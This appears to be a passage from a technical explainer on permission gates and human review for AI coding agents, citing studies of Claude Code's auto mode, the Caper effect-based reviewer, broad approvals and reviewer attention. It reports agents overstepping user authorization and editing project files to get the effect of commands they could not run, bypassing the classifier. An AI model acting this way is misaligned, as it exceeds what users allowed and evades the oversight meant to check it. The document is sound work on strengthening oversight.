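*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reported much worse results for Claude Code's auto mode, which missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorization. Ji, Li and colleagues tested it on 128 tasks from AmPermBench, their set of deliberately ambiguous requests about running and maintaining software. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which systems the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable.

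Part of the reason was that 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier never reviewed. Agents sometimes edited a file to get the effect of a command they couldn't run. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Making it stricter would have blocked even more acceptable actions.

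Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to differences in the tasks. AmPermBench consists of hard cases, so its miss rate doesn't apply to everyday work. But vague instructions are common in practice, and *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests several agents and models on such instructions and finds that all of them overstep.

More context can help with some of these cases. By August, Anthropic had given the classifier information about unsaved work before commands that could discard it, and about whether code was going to a public or private destination. It had also added a category of actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to outsiders. These changes don't help with edits inside the project, which still bypass the classifier in the version Wu and colleagues describe.

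*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that even a perfect model can't resolve an ambiguity if the user never supplied the necessary facts. If the engineer writes "remove the old customers", the agent can't tell whether she means two years of inactivity or five. Asking her once at the start would be better than guessing or asking her to approve each deletion.

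#### Judging what a command did

Wu and colleagues tried to improve automated review by showing the reviewer a command's effects. Their system, Caper, saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command in the original and gives a language model a short report of what changed. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the saved copy.

The tests covered 682 development tasks with a risk of harm and 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file.

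| System | Development tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-tool tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Caper in the researchers' own software | 6.7% | 7.8% |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison because they used the same agent and surrounding software. Both also used an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the auto mode figures don't measure Anthropic's usual classifier. The hidden-tool tasks were unusually hard for any reviewer that reads only commands, because the commands didn't show the damage.

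Wu and colleagues also gave Caper a harmless version of each hidden-tool task, and it blocked 1% of them. The same reviewer blocked 61.8% without the report of effects, so the report made it less disruptive as well as safer.

Caper also avoids the time-of-check to time-of-use gap inside the workspace, because it keeps the exact result the reviewer approved instead of running the command again. Payments and emails still need approval beforehand, since restoring a folder doesn't undo them.

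#### Why Anthropic still recommends manual review

Anthropic advises reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand, even though the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than the 1,053 testers did. In its spring article, Anthropic says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review", and the testers did not review carefully. The advice makes sense if manual review is rare enough for people to do it properly.

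### Is a broad approval a long window under another name?

A broad approval is largely equivalent to a long validity window. If an engineer lets an agent delete inactive customers for a year, the validity window is a year, whatever the software calls it. In one respect, a broad approval is riskier than a long window on a single action. Approval of one deletion goes stale only if something affecting that deletion changes, but a broad approval can go stale when any record the agent might select changes, and the agent may keep acting on the approval afterwards.

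Switching on auto mode also gives a standing approval, in this case to a classifier that reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic has changed the classifier since people started using it, so a user who switched on auto mode in spring may have a different reviewer by autumn. The changes so far aim to make it safer, but the user didn't approve the individual decisions of either version.

A broad approval therefore needs limits on scope, amount and number of actions as well as on time. Suppose a company lets an agent refund customers for late deliveries:

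| Limit | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | late deliveries only | refunds for other reasons |
| Amount | $100 per refund and $2,000 in total | large losses |
| Count | 50 refunds | a long run of small mistakes |
| Time | one week | use of the approval after the refund policy has changed |

With only the scope limit, the time limit and the $100 cap, a faulty agent could make 1,000 wrong refunds in an afternoon and lose $100,000. The total limit stops it after 20 refunds of $100. If the wrong refunds are $5 each, the count limit stops it after 50, at a loss of $250. If the agent makes three refunds a week, neither of these two limits matters much, but a person still has to review the approval when the time limit expires.

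For higher-risk operations, AWS advises either disallowing standing approvals or asking the person to reconfirm them on a fixed schedule. It opposes approvals that cover every future operation of a type, since they remove human oversight from those operations.

### Keeping the remaining reviews attentive

Fewer requests give people more time for each one, but people also need to see the right information. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each used one of four approval screens to judge 12 requests, six of them harmful.

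The simplest screen showed a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth showed the same facts as the third but stated the important connection explicitly, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
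|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence in words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that stating the consequence lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Stating the consequence made no difference when the harm depended on several earlier steps, and people approved seven of 30 such requests with each screen.

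These figures suggest that reviewing fewer requests can catch more harmful ones if the company selects them better than chance, even if imperfectly. The fourth screen takes about twice as long as the first, so in the same time the engineer can review about half as many requests. With the first screen, she reviews everything and catches 45% of the harmful requests. With the fourth, she catches about 76% of the harmful requests she sees. If the company picks her half at random, she catches only 38% of all harmful requests. If the company's sorting puts 80% of the harmful requests in her half, she catches 61%. To match the first screen, the sorting has to put about 59% of the harmful requests in her half.

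In practice, far fewer than half of all requests are harmful, and people tend to miss rare problems. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when harmful requests are rare, but their short sessions didn't test this.

Mitchell and colleagues collect measures that might help people stay attentive over longer periods:

- Ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation.
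- Ask what assumption an important approval depends on.
- Group related actions so that the reviewer can judge them together.
- Plant known errors, and give reviewers a break or further training if they miss them.
- Rotate reviewers between tasks and limit how long they work without a break.
- Choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work.

The last measure would rule out the engineer in the customer records example, because she wants her own clean-up finished. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking how quickly people approve requests is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to score well on the metric instead of reviewing well.

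They base these proposals on earlier research into automation and human attention, and did not test them on people approving agents' actions. The approval screens and ConLeash have been tested that way, but only in small studies. Two related ideas, varied warnings and practice with frequent targets, have helped people in other settings.

Planted errors are probably the best measure to try first, because they show how many bad requests reviewers catch. A company could plant the same errors for two groups of reviewers, one that gets every request and one that gets only the riskiest, and compare their detection rates. It would also have to count the harmful actions that never reached the second group.
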